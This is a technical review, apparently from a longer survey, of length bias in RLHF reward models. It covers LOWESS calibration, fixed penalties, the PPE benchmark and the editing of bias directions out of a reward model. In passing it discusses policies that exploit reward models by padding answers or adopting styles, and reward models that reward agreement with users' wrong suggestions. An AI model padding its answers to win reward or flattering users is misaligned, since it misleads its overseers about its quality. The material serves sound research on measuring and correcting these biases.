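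4. Measure the gap between each reward and the trend, and call the median gap m. Multiply each answer's weight by (1 − (gap/6m)²)², or by zero if the gap exceeds 6m, then fit the lines again. This keeps a few freakish rewards from bending the curve.
5. Repeat step 4 a few times, then subtract the trend from every reward.

For the larger batches, Huang and colleagues used an f of one third and three rounds of reweighting. They call one third the default of their software library, though the statsmodels documentation gives two thirds. On RewardBench they used 0.9, which makes the curve fairly stiff. The choice of f probably matters little, since the average gain on RewardBench stayed between 2.7 and 3.0 points for every f from 0.1 to 1.0.

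### A fixed penalty per character

The usual alternative is to subtract a fixed amount for each character:

corrected reward = r(x) − α · length

With α at 0.001, as in Huang and colleagues' main tests, an answer loses one point per 1,000 characters. In the example, A loses 0.5 points and B loses 2.0, so A leads by 0.6, as it did with local averages. The two methods agree only because I made the example's trend rise by exactly 0.001 points per character.

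If another reward model ranks every answer the same way but gives scores 100 times as large, A scores 190 and B scores 280. The penalty only reduces B's lead from 90 points to 88.5, while local averages still put A ahead. If the scores are instead a tenth of their original size, the penalty would make length decide nearly every comparison. It would put A ahead by 1.41 points, compared with 0.06 using local averages.

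Real reward models differ this much in scale. The next table shows the pooled correlation between reward and length on RewardBench for four of them.

| Reward model | Original | Fixed penalty | LOWESS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| GRM (sftreg version) | 0.32 | 0.20 | −0.04 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 0.31 | 0.31 | −0.01 |
| OffsetBias | −0.04 | −0.30 | −0.04 |

The penalty did not help Eurus, whose rewards spread over hundreds of points. OffsetBias had almost no length bias until the penalty made it favour short answers.

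Much of LOWESS's advantage on RewardBench comes from adapting to each model's scale. Huang and colleagues tried ten values of α, the slope of a linear length penalty, and the best raised the average score by 2.18 points. When they first put every model's rewards on a common scale, the penalty raised the average by 2.75 points, compared with 2.93 for LOWESS. A straight line therefore does nearly as well as a curve once its slope suits the model. But that slope is hard to find, since it depends on the answers as well as the reward model, and some values of α sharply reduced accuracy.

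### When better answers are longer

The independence assumption is the weakest of the three. In the example, answers of 2,000 characters scored 1.5 points more on average than answers of 500. Suppose only 0.9 of this is bias and the other 0.6 is because the longer answers are better. LOWESS can't separate the two, so it subtracts all 1.5 points and leaves the long answers 0.6 too low. If the fuller reply about Python lists deserved to beat the short reply by 0.4 points, it would instead lose by 0.2.

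Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, tested what happens to such answers when a reward model ignores length. They used WebGPT, where many questions ask for an explanation a five-year-old could follow and people often prefer the longer answer. An ordinary reward model agreed with the human choice in 62.2% of pairs. Two methods that remove the effect of length during training lowered this to 59.1% and 57.9%. In pairs where people had chosen the longer answer, the error rate rose from 19% to 44% and 45%. Some rise was inevitable, because a preference for length helps in those pairs. The fall in overall accuracy is better evidence that the methods removed something people cared about. Neither method is LOWESS, but LOWESS also removes the whole association between reward and length.

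Subtracting the length trend can also err in favor of long answers. In mathematical reasoning, longer answers are more often wrong, perhaps because a model keeps writing when it hasn't found a solution. If reward falls with length, the trend then partly reflects quality, and subtracting it would raise the scores of long wrong answers.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, found a length bias when they used a critic, a network trained to predict whether an answer will prove correct, as a reward model. Among answers to the same problem with the same outcome, longer ones still scored lower, with a correlation of −0.43. To isolate this bias, they took 512 answers whose correctness they had checked and estimated, separately for correct and incorrect answers, how the score changed with length. Subtracting this trend preserves the gap between correct and incorrect answers. The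 method suits mathematics, but it needs answers with known outcomes, which most open-ended requests don't have.

Huang and colleagues offer a cruder adjustment for cases where independence fails. They multiply the estimated trend by a constant γ before subtracting it:

corrected difference = r(x₁) − r(x₂) − γ · (trend₁ − trend₂)

A γ of 1 is ordinary calibration. If 0.9 points of a 1.5-point trend are bias, the right γ is 0.6. But choosing γ this way requires knowing in advance what share of the trend is bias, and the scores and lengths alone aren't enough to determine it.

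### The original results on RewardBench

Huang and colleagues published their results in 2024, and a 2026 re-test by Lamparth and colleagues qualifies them. Huang's team tested 33 reward models on RewardBench. For each model, they fitted the length trend to all 5,970 answers in the benchmark without looking at which were correct. The table shows the change in RewardBench score, which is the average accuracy over four groups of prompts.

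| Correction | Average change | Largest gain | Largest loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed penalty | +2.18 | +5.97 | −1.76 |
| Local averages | +2.29 | +8.34 | −2.73 |
| LOWESS | +2.93 | +9.01 | −1.03 |
| Penalty, then LOWESS | +3.11 | +9.22 | −1.02 |

Five of the 33 models lost accuracy with LOWESS and four with the combined version, none by much more than a point.

The combined version's 0.18-point lead is puzzling because the two versions should give identical scores. A locally fitted line reproduces any straight line exactly, so LOWESS should include the linear penalty in the trend, and subtracting the trend should then cancel the penalty. The extra points probably come from an implementation detail, so 2.93 is the safer estimate of the method's gain.

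LOWESS was also more reliable than local averages on another kind of reward model, policy models trained with DPO. These can score an answer by how much its probability changed during training. Across 46 such models, LOWESS improved results by 1.6 points on average. Local averages improved them by 0.7, but lowered one model, Qwen1.5-72B-Chat, from 71.5 to 49.9.

RewardBench favors short answers, so the gains on it need a large caveat. Always picking the shorter answer is right in 60% of the benchmark's cases and in 90% of the Chat-Hard cases, where it beats all five reward models in the CHARM experiments. Reducing a reward model's preference for long answers should therefore raise its score even if it gets no better at judging quality. Huang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Reward models with a stronger preference for length gained more on Chat-Hard, with a correlation of 0.76.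 The best γ on RewardBench was 1.4, which overcorrects for length and so favors short answers.

Calibration with LOWESS reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.293 to 0.023, compared with 0.209 for the fixed penalty. This result was close to guaranteed, because the team measured the correlation on the same answers it had used to fit the curve. The correlation was also pooled across prompts, and Fein and colleagues point out that corrections judged on pooled data may not hold when choosing among answers to one prompt.

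LOWESS reversed few preferences in models without length bias. The more strongly a model's rewards correlated with length, in either direction, the more of its preferences the correction reversed (a correlation of 0.84).

The method also works for other countable features. Huang and colleagues replaced length with the number of markdown headers, lists and bold strings, and LOWESS raised the average RewardBench score by 1.86 points. Correcting for length and markdown together raised it by 2.58 points, less than correcting for length alone. They suggest this may be because the two features overlap and the distance measure treats both as equally important.

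### Ranking 184 language models

To compare reward scores with human votes, Huang and colleagues used reward models to rank 184 policy models on their answers to AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. They ranked the policy models by win rate against AlpacaEval's baseline, using the reward scores to calculate each win rate.

The team started with the top ten reward models on the RewardBench leaderboard of August 2024. Their main results exclude two models with little length bias, so they show how calibration performs on the eight with more.

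They compared each ranking with Chatbot Arena's raw and length-adjusted rankings. The table gives the rank correlations with the August 2024 versions of both, before and after using LOWESS to subtract the length trend from the reward scores.

| Reward model | With the raw arena ranking | With the length-adjusted ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FsfairX | 0.906 → 0.951 | 0.869 → 0.961 |
| GRM (sftreg version) | 0.910 → 0.939 | 0.874 → 0.961 |
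| GRM (distill version) | 0.911 → 0.933 | 0.872 → 0.957 |
| Mistral-RM-for-RAFT | 0.874 → 0.898 | 0.831 → 0.921 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 0.871 → 0.882 | 0.835 → 0.908 |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.905 → 0.882 | 0.898 → 0.907 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 0.839 → 0.854 | 0.799 → 0.883 |
| BTRM | 0.868 → 0.822 | 0.843 → 0.868 |
| Average | 0.886 → 0.895 | 0.853 → 0.921 |

All eight reward models agreed better with the raw arena ranking before calibration and with the length-adjusted ranking afterwards. Arena voters like longer answers, so the raw ranking favours wordy models. The uncalibrated reward models also favoured them, which increased their agreement with the raw ranking. LOWESS removes this preference from the reward scores but not from the votes, so the calibrated scores agree better with an arena ranking that has also been adjusted for length.

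Some of the rise from 0.853 to 0.921 therefore comes from removing length from both the reward scores and the ranking. The raw ranking is a harder test, because removing length from the reward scores should reduce agreement with voters who like length. Agreement still rose for six of the eight reward models, which suggests those six rewarded length more than the voters did. But the average gain was only 0.01, and agreement fell for InternLM2-7B and BTRM.

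One possible cause is that LOWESS uses only rewards and lengths, not which model wrote each answer. By contrast, the regressions behind style control and AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate give each model its own quality term. If better policy models also tend to write longer answers, the LOWESS curve includes part of their lead, and subtracting the curve removes it. The damage seems limited in practice, since LOWESS did about as well as the length-controlled regression on these eight reward models.

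LOWESS also worked on AlpacaEval's own judge, GPT-4 Turbo. Because the judge compares answers in pairs, Huang and colleagues converted its probabilities into score differences and fitted the curve to differences in length. The judge's agreement with the length-adjusted arena ranking rose from 0.917 to 0.965, while its agreement with the raw ranking barely changed, from 0.944 to 0.947.

The fixed penalty was much less reliable here than on RewardBench. It left Eurus's agreement with the length-adjusted ranking at 0.799 and cut InternLM2-7B's from 0.898 to 0.706. Answers differ more in length in AlpacaEval, where under 40% of pairs differ by less than 600 characters, compared with about 60% in RewardBench. A penalty that suits RewardBench can therefore be too strong for AlpacaEval.

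### Gameability

Gameability measures how much a policy model's win rate changes when it is instructed to be brief or detailed. Five policy models answered the AlpacaEval prompts three times, once normally, once with an instruction to "give as much detail as possible", and once with an instruction to be as concise as possible while keeping all the necessary information. Gameability is the normalised variance of the three win rates, averaged over the five models. A value of zero would mean that the instructions made no difference to win rates.

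The eight reward models started between 21% and 38%. LOWESS brought all of them down to between 9% and 12%, while the fixed penalty left them between 12% and 38%. For comparison, AlpacaEval's judge scored 27.9% before length control and 11.0% after it.

Applying a penalty before LOWESS gave the best results on RewardBench, but it did much worse than LOWESS alone on seven of the eight models and raised InternLM2-7B's gameability from 21.2% to 25.6%. LOWESS should have cancelled the penalty, making the figures for the two versions the same, so the code seems to have left some of the penalty in the scores.

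Low gameability is desirable, but the ideal isn't necessarily zero. A model told to be concise may omit something the user needed, and a good evaluator should then give it a lower win rate.

### Training with the corrected scores

The last experiment used the corrected rewards to train two policy models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9b-it, with DPO. Two reward models, FsfairX and GRM, scored the five sampled answers to each instruction. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one, and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. Each cell below gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, followed by the average answer length in characters.

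| Policy and reward model | Before DPO | Original rewards | Fixed penalty | LOWESS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3, FsfairX | 23.9% (1,967) | 41.8% (2,404) | 50.0% (1,989) | 51.4% (1,867) |
| Llama 3, GRM | 23.9% (1,967) | 41.0% (2,438) | 48.4% (1,996) | 50.5% (1,858) |
| Gemma 2, FsfairX | 47.0% (1,521) | 62.8% (2,365) | 67.5% (1,491) | 69.5% (1,798) |
| Gemma 2, GRM | 47.0% (1,521) | 63.2% (2,106) | 66.3% (1,426) | 70.5% (1,780) |

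Training on the original rewards made answers 22% to 55% longer. Training on the LOWESS-corrected rewards made Llama's answers slightly shorter and Gemma's about 18% longer.

LOWESS raised the win rate by 7 to 10 points over the original rewards in all four cases. This gain is too consistent to be chance, but some of it may come from length itself, because the length-controlled win rate is still somewhat sensitive to length. The advantage over the fixed penalty is less certain. It was 4.2 points in one case and 1.4 to 2.1 points in the other three, which is about the size of the sampling error with 805 prompts. The fixed penalty produces most of the improvement in these cases, probably because all five answers to a prompt come from the same policy model and so differ less in length.

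Huang and colleagues also tested the trained models on eight benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and instruction following. These are the average scores.

| Policy and reward model | Before DPO | Original rewards | Fixed penalty | LOWESS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3, FsfairX | 62.7 | 60.5 | 61.8 | 61.9 |
| Llama 3, GRM | 62.7 | 60.9 | 62.1 | 61.8 |
| Gemma 2, FsfairX | 63.7 | 58.9 | 60.5 | 60.8 |
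| Gemma 2, GRM | 63.7 | 55.3 | 57.3 | 58.3 |

DPO lowered the scores in every case, and lowered them more for Gemma, possibly because the team trained it with a higher learning rate. Both corrections recovered part of what was lost. LOWESS recovered between 36% and 67% of the loss, and did better than the penalty in three of the four cases.

The team repeated the training with smaller values of γ, which subtract only part of the trend. For Llama 3 with FsfairX, the win rate rose from 41.8% at γ = 0 to 48.1% at 0.6 and 51.4% at 1, while the average answer shrank from 2,404 characters to 2,194 and then 1,867. Gemma's results were less steady, but its win rates were also highest at 1. No training run used γ above 1, so the results don't show whether a stronger correction would have helped further or started to reduce quality.

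## Preference Proxy Evaluations: whether agreement with arena votes predicts training results

The direct way to find out whether a corrected reward model works is to train a policy model with it, which is slow and expensive. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) to find cheaper measurements that predict the outcome. They used nine reward models to train nine policy models and had arena visitors vote on the results. A reward model's accuracy at picking the answer people preferred in a single comparison predicted the votes fairly well, but its accuracy at ranking whole models in the arena's order, the kind of agreement CHARM improves, barely predicted them.

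### What the benchmark contains

One half of PPE consists of 16,038 arena votes in which 6,120 people compared pairs of answers from 20 models. The prompts are in more than 121 languages.

The other half uses 2,555 prompts whose answers a program can check, taken from existing tests of general knowledge, mathematics, graduate-level science, Python programming and instruction following. One of four models wrote 32 answers to each prompt. Frick and colleagues generally dropped prompts where fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were correct, because these reveal little about a reward model's judgement.

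PPE computes twelve metrics. Seven use the votes:

- Accuracy is the share of pairs, excluding ties, in which the reward model scores the preferred answer higher.
- Spearman and Kendall correlations compare the reward model's ranking of the 20 models with the human ranking.
- Row-wise Pearson correlation compares the models' win rates against each other with the human ones.
- Three further metrics test whether the reward model is confident about the right differences between models.

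The other five metrics use the checkable answers. They include accuracy on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, and the quality of the answer the reward model picks from 32 candidates.

### Single comparisons and whole rankings

Suppose models A and B each answer ten prompts, and people prefer A's answer on the first six. For each prompt, the table shows which answer people prefer and which answer each of two imaginary reward models, X and Y, scores higher.

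| | Prompts 1–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7–8 | 9–10 | Wins for A | Agreement with people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | A | A | A | B | B | 6 | |
| Reward model X | B | B | A | A | A | 6 | 2 of 10 |
| Reward model Y | B | A | A | B | B | 4 | 8 of 10 |

X ranks A first and gives it exactly the human win rate, but it is wrong about eight of the ten pairs. Y is right about eight pairs but ranks the models in the wrong order.

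Real reward models show the same split, though less starkly. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had the lowest accuracy, 56.6%, of the 29 reward models and AI judges in PPE's main table. Yet its ranking of the 20 models had a Spearman correlation of 0.95 with the human ranking, the highest of any reward model. Each of the 20 models appears in about 1,600 pairs, so even a slight tendency to favour better answers puts them in the right order if the errors are spread evenly across them.

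A baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel shows the reverse pattern. Judging by its name and scores, it picks the longer answer. Its accuracy was 59.8%, higher than five of the 13 real reward models, but its Spearman correlation was only 0.34. Length therefore helps predict which of two answers a voter will choose, but it is a poor predictor of which models voters like best.

### Training with nine reward models

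For the training experiment, Frick and colleagues took 8,000 prompts, mostly from the arena, and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 answers to each. Every reward model scored the same answers. For each prompt, they used each reward model's top-scoring answer as the chosen answer and drew the rejected one at random from that model's ranking. They then used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs.

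Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the nine trained models and three untrained Llama models over six days in September 2024, casting 12,190 votes. The models were paired only with each other. The 95% confidence intervals extend about 9 points either way.

| Reward model used in training | Accuracy on pairs | Spearman correlation | Arena score after training | With style control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
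| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1,216 | 1,209 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1,209 | 1,203 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1,204 | 1,201 |
| OffsetBias | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1,200 | 1,197 |
| ArmoRM | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1,189 | 1,185 |
| None (untrained Llama 3.1 8B) | – | – | 1,178 | 1,177 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1,176 | 1,171 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1,173 | 1,170 |
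| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1,173 | 1,170 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1,172 | 1,170 |

The best reward model raised Llama's score by 38 points, enough to win about 55% of votes against the untrained version. Four of the nine reward models produced no improvement, including Skywork-Gemma, which had ranked the 20 models well.

Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their evaluations and the arena scores after training. In the table, the correlation with those scores was 0.71 for accuracy and −0.05 for the Spearman correlation. Accuracy predicted the scores best, at 0.80, when the team gave most weight to the kinds of prompt on which each reward model did worst. Their explanation is that training can exploit a weakness in any one domain.

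A plausible reason for the difference between accuracy and ranking agreement is that all 16 answers to a prompt came from the same policy model, so DPO never used the reward model's scores to compare one model with another. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* therefore suggests using accuracy to choose a reward model for training and Spearman correlation to choose a judge for ranking models.

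With only nine models, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.77 is wide, from about 0.22 to 0.95. The paper also computes more than 70 correlations, and with nine models about one in 130 would reach 0.77 by chance. The best figure is therefore probably too high, though not necessarily a fluke, because many of the metrics overlap.

The correlation for accuracy also depends heavily on the two Athene models, falling from 0.71 to 0.28 without them. Four people worked on both the benchmark and Athene. The votes were blind, so this overlap can't have influenced them, but two reward models from one developer are hardly independent observations. The finding that ranking agreement predicts training results poorly is more robust, since its correlation without the Athene models is −0.62. I would trust the experiment's evidence against ranking agreement more than its evidence for accuracy.

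### What this means for calibrating average win rates

A method that adjusts only average win rates would leave reward model X unchanged, because X's win rate already matches the human rate even though X misjudges eight pairs out of ten.

Reward model Y overrates B, so calibration would lower B's scores until A won six comparisons. This would flip B's two narrowest wins. If those were on prompts 1 and 2, Y would agree with people on all ten pairs. If they were on prompts 7 and 8, agreement would fall from eight pairs to six, even though the win rate would be correct.

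Row-wise Pearson correlation, which compares win rates, is the PPE metric closest to what CHARM adjusts. Across the nine reward models, its correlation with the arena scores after training was 0.33, between the figures for accuracy and ranking agreement. Zhu and colleagues' closer match with arena win rates is therefore weak evidence of how well a policy model trained on the calibrated scores will do.

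Calibration may still be useful for training. If CHARM's new labels are better, accuracy on single comparisons will rise too, but that has to be measured separately. CHARM's average gain on RM-Bench was under a point, whereas the nine reward models here differed by up to 10 points in accuracy and still predicted the votes imperfectly. Scoring PPE's 16,038 pairs before and after calibration would take little compute and would test more directly whether CHARM improves agreement with arena voters.

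### Length and style

Arena voters tend to favor longer answers, so a reward model could do well in this experiment partly by making answers longer. Style control, which adjusts for length and markdown, suggests that this was a small part of the gain. With it, Athene-RM-70B's lead over the untrained Llama shrinks from 38 points to 32, and the five successful reward models stay in the same order. The correlation between accuracy and training results falls from 0.71 to 0.66. Frick and colleagues found no change in how well the metrics based on checkable answers predicted the results.

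Favoring longer answers also earns a much lower score on those metrics. The verbosity baseline picked the correct answer in only 46% of pairs on average, and in 31% of the programming pairs, where longer answers were evidently more often wrong. Checking both halves of the benchmark therefore helps a developer tell whether a reward model has learned more than a preference for long answers.

PPE also gives separate results for pairs in which the shorter answer won. Eurus-RM-7B was right in only 40% of these, compared with 62% of all pairs, which points to a strong preference for length. Nemotron-4-340B did best, with 63%, slightly above its overall accuracy. However, training with Nemotron produced the lowest-scoring policy model, while training with InternLM2-7B, which scored 46%, produced the third best. Across all nine reward models, accuracy on these pairs had a correlation of −0.36 with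 the arena scores after training, and −0.37 with style control. These results show that resisting length bias isn't enough to make a reward model good for training, though a weak negative correlation across so few models is no evidence that length bias helps.

RewardBench was an even worse predictor. Among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with lower arena scores after training. This may be partly because RewardBench favours short answers, while arena voters favour long ones. The team also chose only reward models with high RewardBench scores, and such a narrow range makes any correlation less reliable.

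### Matching the reward model to the policy

Frick and colleagues acknowledge that DPO on a single starting model may not represent other kinds of training. Malik and colleagues tested PPO the following year while validating RewardBench 2. They trained Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, with each of 17 reward models and averaged the results over nine automated benchmarks. The model scored 54.1 before this training. They also used the reward models for best-of-N sampling with 16 answers per prompt.

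| Reward models | Number | Accuracy on PPE votes | Best-of-16 score | Score after PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same lineage and prompts as the policy | 9 | 59.5–63.5% | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same lineage, different prompts | 2 | 61.0–61.1% | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 63.2–63.5% | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Deliberately bad | 3 | 36.2–62.2% | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

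The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest RewardBench 2 scores and gave the best results in best-of-16 sampling, but they barely improved the policy in PPO. Excluding the deliberately bad models, accuracy on PPE's votes correlates at 0.88 with the best-of-16 scores and −0.29 with the PPO scores.

Malik and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to lineage, meaning the sequence of models from which a reward model was built. The mismatch was not large, since Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model and differ only in their later training. The team tested only reward models that use the same tokenizer as the policy, so the results don't show what happens with a more distant model family.

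The nine well-matched reward models had RewardBench 2 scores ranging from 49.8 to 68.5, but their PPO results differed by only 1.2 points. Accuracy helped identify very bad reward models but was nearly useless for choosing among the decent ones. On this evidence, a calibration that adds a point or two of accuracy may make no visible difference to PPO results, and a developer would do better to apply the same calibration to a reward model built from the policy's own lineage.

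Shared lineage between the reward model and the policy doesn't explain the earlier DPO results. Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B has the same Llama base as the policy that Frick and colleagues trained but didn't improve that policy, while InternLM2-7B did. Perhaps shared lineage matters more in PPO, where the policy keeps writing new answers and the reward model must score text unlike its training data. The two studies also measured different outcomes, human votes in one and automated benchmarks in the other.

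### Equal accuracy, opposite results

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example of accuracy failing to predict training results. It compared two generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before choosing an answer. Qwen3-14B agreed with 65.2% of PPE's votes and RRM-32B with 65.1%, and they were within a point of each other on two other benchmarks. The team used each one to train Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning. Rewards rose steadily in both runs, but only the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of science, code, instruction following and general ability. The one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

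Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to reward models choosing the right reply for the wrong reason. For example, a reward model may prefer the more sympathetic of two replies to an upset user only because it has bullet points. The model ranks the pair correctly, but a policy trained on it learns to write bullet points. Among the PPE pairs that RRM-32B judged correctly, its reasoning failed to match a reference explanation 62% of the time, compared with 37% for Qwen3-14B.

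Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations and also judged the matches, so these percentages partly measure agreement with Gemini. Qwen3-14B also belongs to the same family as the policy it trained, which may have helped. With only two reward models, the experiment can't separate these causes, but it does show that equal accuracy on arena votes doesn't guarantee similar training results. Accuracy can also hide length bias, because a reward model that picks the better answer for being longer is scored as correct but trains the policy to pad its answers.

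Pair accuracy is still a common stand-in for training results. *CSPF* (2026), a method for judging answers that have no checkable solution, uses it as the main metric and cites PPE's findings as the reason. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) instead tests its benchmark against best-of-N sampling and PPO, and reports a higher correlation with the resulting policies than other benchmarks have.

*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) suggests measuring how good people find the reward model's top-scoring answers, rather than how well scores and human ratings agree on average. It uses a small set of answers, each with several human ratings, to forecast how quality will change as optimisation gets stronger. The equivalent check for length bias would be whether people still prefer the longest of a reward model's top-scoring answers.

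## Editing length out of the reward model itself

Fein and colleagues change how a reward model calculates its score, whereas CHARM retrains the model on new labels and LOWESS adjusts scores the model has already produced. The model's final layer, the reward head, computes the score from the answer's internal representation, which is a long list of numbers. If the representation encodes length along one direction, removing that direction should stop length from affecting the score. The edit needs no arena votes or retraining.

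### Finding and removing the direction

To find the direction, the team collects long correct answers and short correct answers to the same questions. It records the representation h of each answer at the last token, just before the reward head, and subtracts one average from the other:

p = normalise(average h of long answers − average h of short answers)

Normalising gives p a length of one. For every new answer, the edit subtracts the part of h that lies along p, and the reward head scores what remains:

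h_new = h − α (p · h) p

The strength α is 1 for length, which removes the component completely. To remove several biases at once, the team first makes the bias directions perpendicular to one another, then subtracts the component along each.

Both groups of answers are correct, so p should contain little information about correctness, a safeguard that LOWESS lacks. But p still contains anything else that separates the long answers from the short ones, including fuller explanations.

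Suppose a representation has only two numbers, the reward head w is (1, 2), and p is (0.6, 0.8). The score is then the first number plus twice the second.

| Answer | h | Original score | Component along p | Score after the edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short and correct | (1, 1) | 3.0 | 1.40 | −0.08 |
| The same answer, padded | (1.6, 1.8) | 5.2 | 2.40 | −0.08 |
| Wrong, medium length | (2, 0.9) | 3.8 | 1.92 | −0.42 |

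Before the edit, padding adds 2.2 points, and the wrong answer scores higher than the short correct one. After the edit, the padded and short versions score the same, and both score higher than the wrong answer.

With a linear reward head, a developer can get the same scores by leaving h alone and editing the head once:

w_new = w − α (p · w) p

In the example, w becomes (−0.32, 0.24). p · w is the change in reward from moving one unit in the direction of longer answers. It is positive if the reward model scores longer answers higher and negative if it scores them lower. Setting α to 1 makes p · w zero in both cases, so the same edit can correct either bias.

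### The grade-school maths test

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempted each problem 100 times, and the team took one correct and one incorrect solution per problem. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same Llama model then expanded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words.

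The reward model had to score the correct solution above the incorrect one, first using the concise version and then the verbose one. Without length bias, it would succeed equally often with both. The table gives accuracy before and after the edit.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| AllenAI (Llama 3.1 8B) | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
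| Skywork V2 (Qwen3 8B) | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3 0.6B) | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

DeBERTa, a reward model from 2023, is biased toward longer solutions. It can't distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of similar length, but it picks the correct one 84% of the time when that solution is much longer. The edit removes this advantage and reduces the model's accuracy to roughly chance.

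The four newer reward models have the opposite bias. Expanding the correct solution lowered the AllenAI model's accuracy by 25 points, so it often preferred a wrong answer to a long correct one. The developers of these models curated their training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this overcorrected. Some of the penalty could be deserved if expanding the solutions introduced mistakes. Fein and colleagues describe checking the original solutions but not the expanded ones.

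The edit recovered most of the loss for three of the newer models. For Skywork's Llama-based model, it recovered only 2 of the 7.5 points lost, which wasn't statistically significant.

### Transfer to RewardBench 2

The team then applied the direction it had found in maths answers to RewardBench 2, whose prompts are much more varied. The correlations below are pooled over all prompts.

| Reward model | Correlation of reward with length | Accuracy |
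| --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 0.611 → 0.067 | 26.4% → 24.2% |
| AllenAI (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.369 → 0.441 | 79.8% → 77.9% |
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3 8B) | 0.296 → 0.305 | 85.4% → 85.4% |
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3 0.6B) | 0.465 → 0.496 | 69.8% → 69.0% |
| Skywork V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.267 → 0.305 | 89.4% → 89.5% |

DeBERTa's correlation almost disappeared, which shows that the direction isn't specific to maths. The correlation rose for the newer models, significantly for AllenAI's. Fein and colleagues interpret the increase as the edit restoring some of the reward that long answers had unfairly lost.

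That reading is plausible, but these correlations can't confirm it. They were positive before the edit, even for models that penalised length in the maths test. Longer answers on RewardBench 2 may often be better, and the pooled correlations also reflect differences between prompts. A rise from 0.369 to 0.441 could mean that the edit corrected a penalty on length or introduced a preference for it. Within-prompt correlations are better evidence, and in the team's best-of-N tests they moved closer to zero on average.

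Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues call the edited models non-inferior, meaning that a statistical test ruled out a loss of five points or more. They chose five points because it is roughly the spread between the top five models on the leaderboard. This rules out serious damage, but the AllenAI model lost two points, which is more than most of the gains that calibration has produced. DeBERTa had little accuracy to lose because it started close to chance.

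Editing can also shrink the margin by which chosen answers outscore rejected ones. For Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average margin was 10.7 points before the edit and 10.1 after it. When the team also removed directions for answer position and expressions of uncertainty, the margin fell to 5.5 points. In reinforcement learning, halving the reward differences has the same effect as doubling the penalty for drifting from the starting model, so a developer would have to reduce β, the weight on that penalty, to compensate.

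The same method worked well on expressions of uncertainty. Opening a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" originally lowered accuracy by 23 points on average, and the edit reduced this drop to nearly zero. The method worked badly on sycophancy. In the worst case, on multiple-choice maths questions, the AllenAI model's agreement with users' wrong suggestions rose from 76% to 89%, while its agreement with helpful ones fell from 96% to 28%. The direction for agreeing with the user evidently also carried useful information.

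### Sensitivity to a model's style

Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models favour the writing style of particular language models. They used ten language models and 4,800 answers that 24 models had written to real users' prompts. For each answer y and language model m, they calculated

style score = s_m(y) − median of s over the other nine models

where s is the log-probability that a model assigns to the answer, divided by the answer's size in bytes. A high style score means that m finds the text more predictable than the other models do. The team then correlated this score with the reward.

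The correlations were weak on average, at 0.08 to 0.12 in absolute value for each reward model, but every reward model had at least one between about 0.2 and 0.4. The largest was 0.37, between the smallest Skywork model's rewards and the style of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Squaring it suggests that this style accounts for about 14% of the variation in how that reward model ranks answers.

Differences in quality could explain part of this. All five reward models favoured text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the three Skywork models disfavoured text typical of the much older Llama 2. Answers that are unusually predictable for a stronger model may be better, and the analysis doesn't hold quality constant.

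The authors expect that removing one linear direction can't fix this bias. They argue that style is entangled with content and that its effect on the reward may come from several nonlinear sources that vary with the prompt. They also cite Lamparth and colleagues' argument that removing one bias can shift training pressure to correlated biases.

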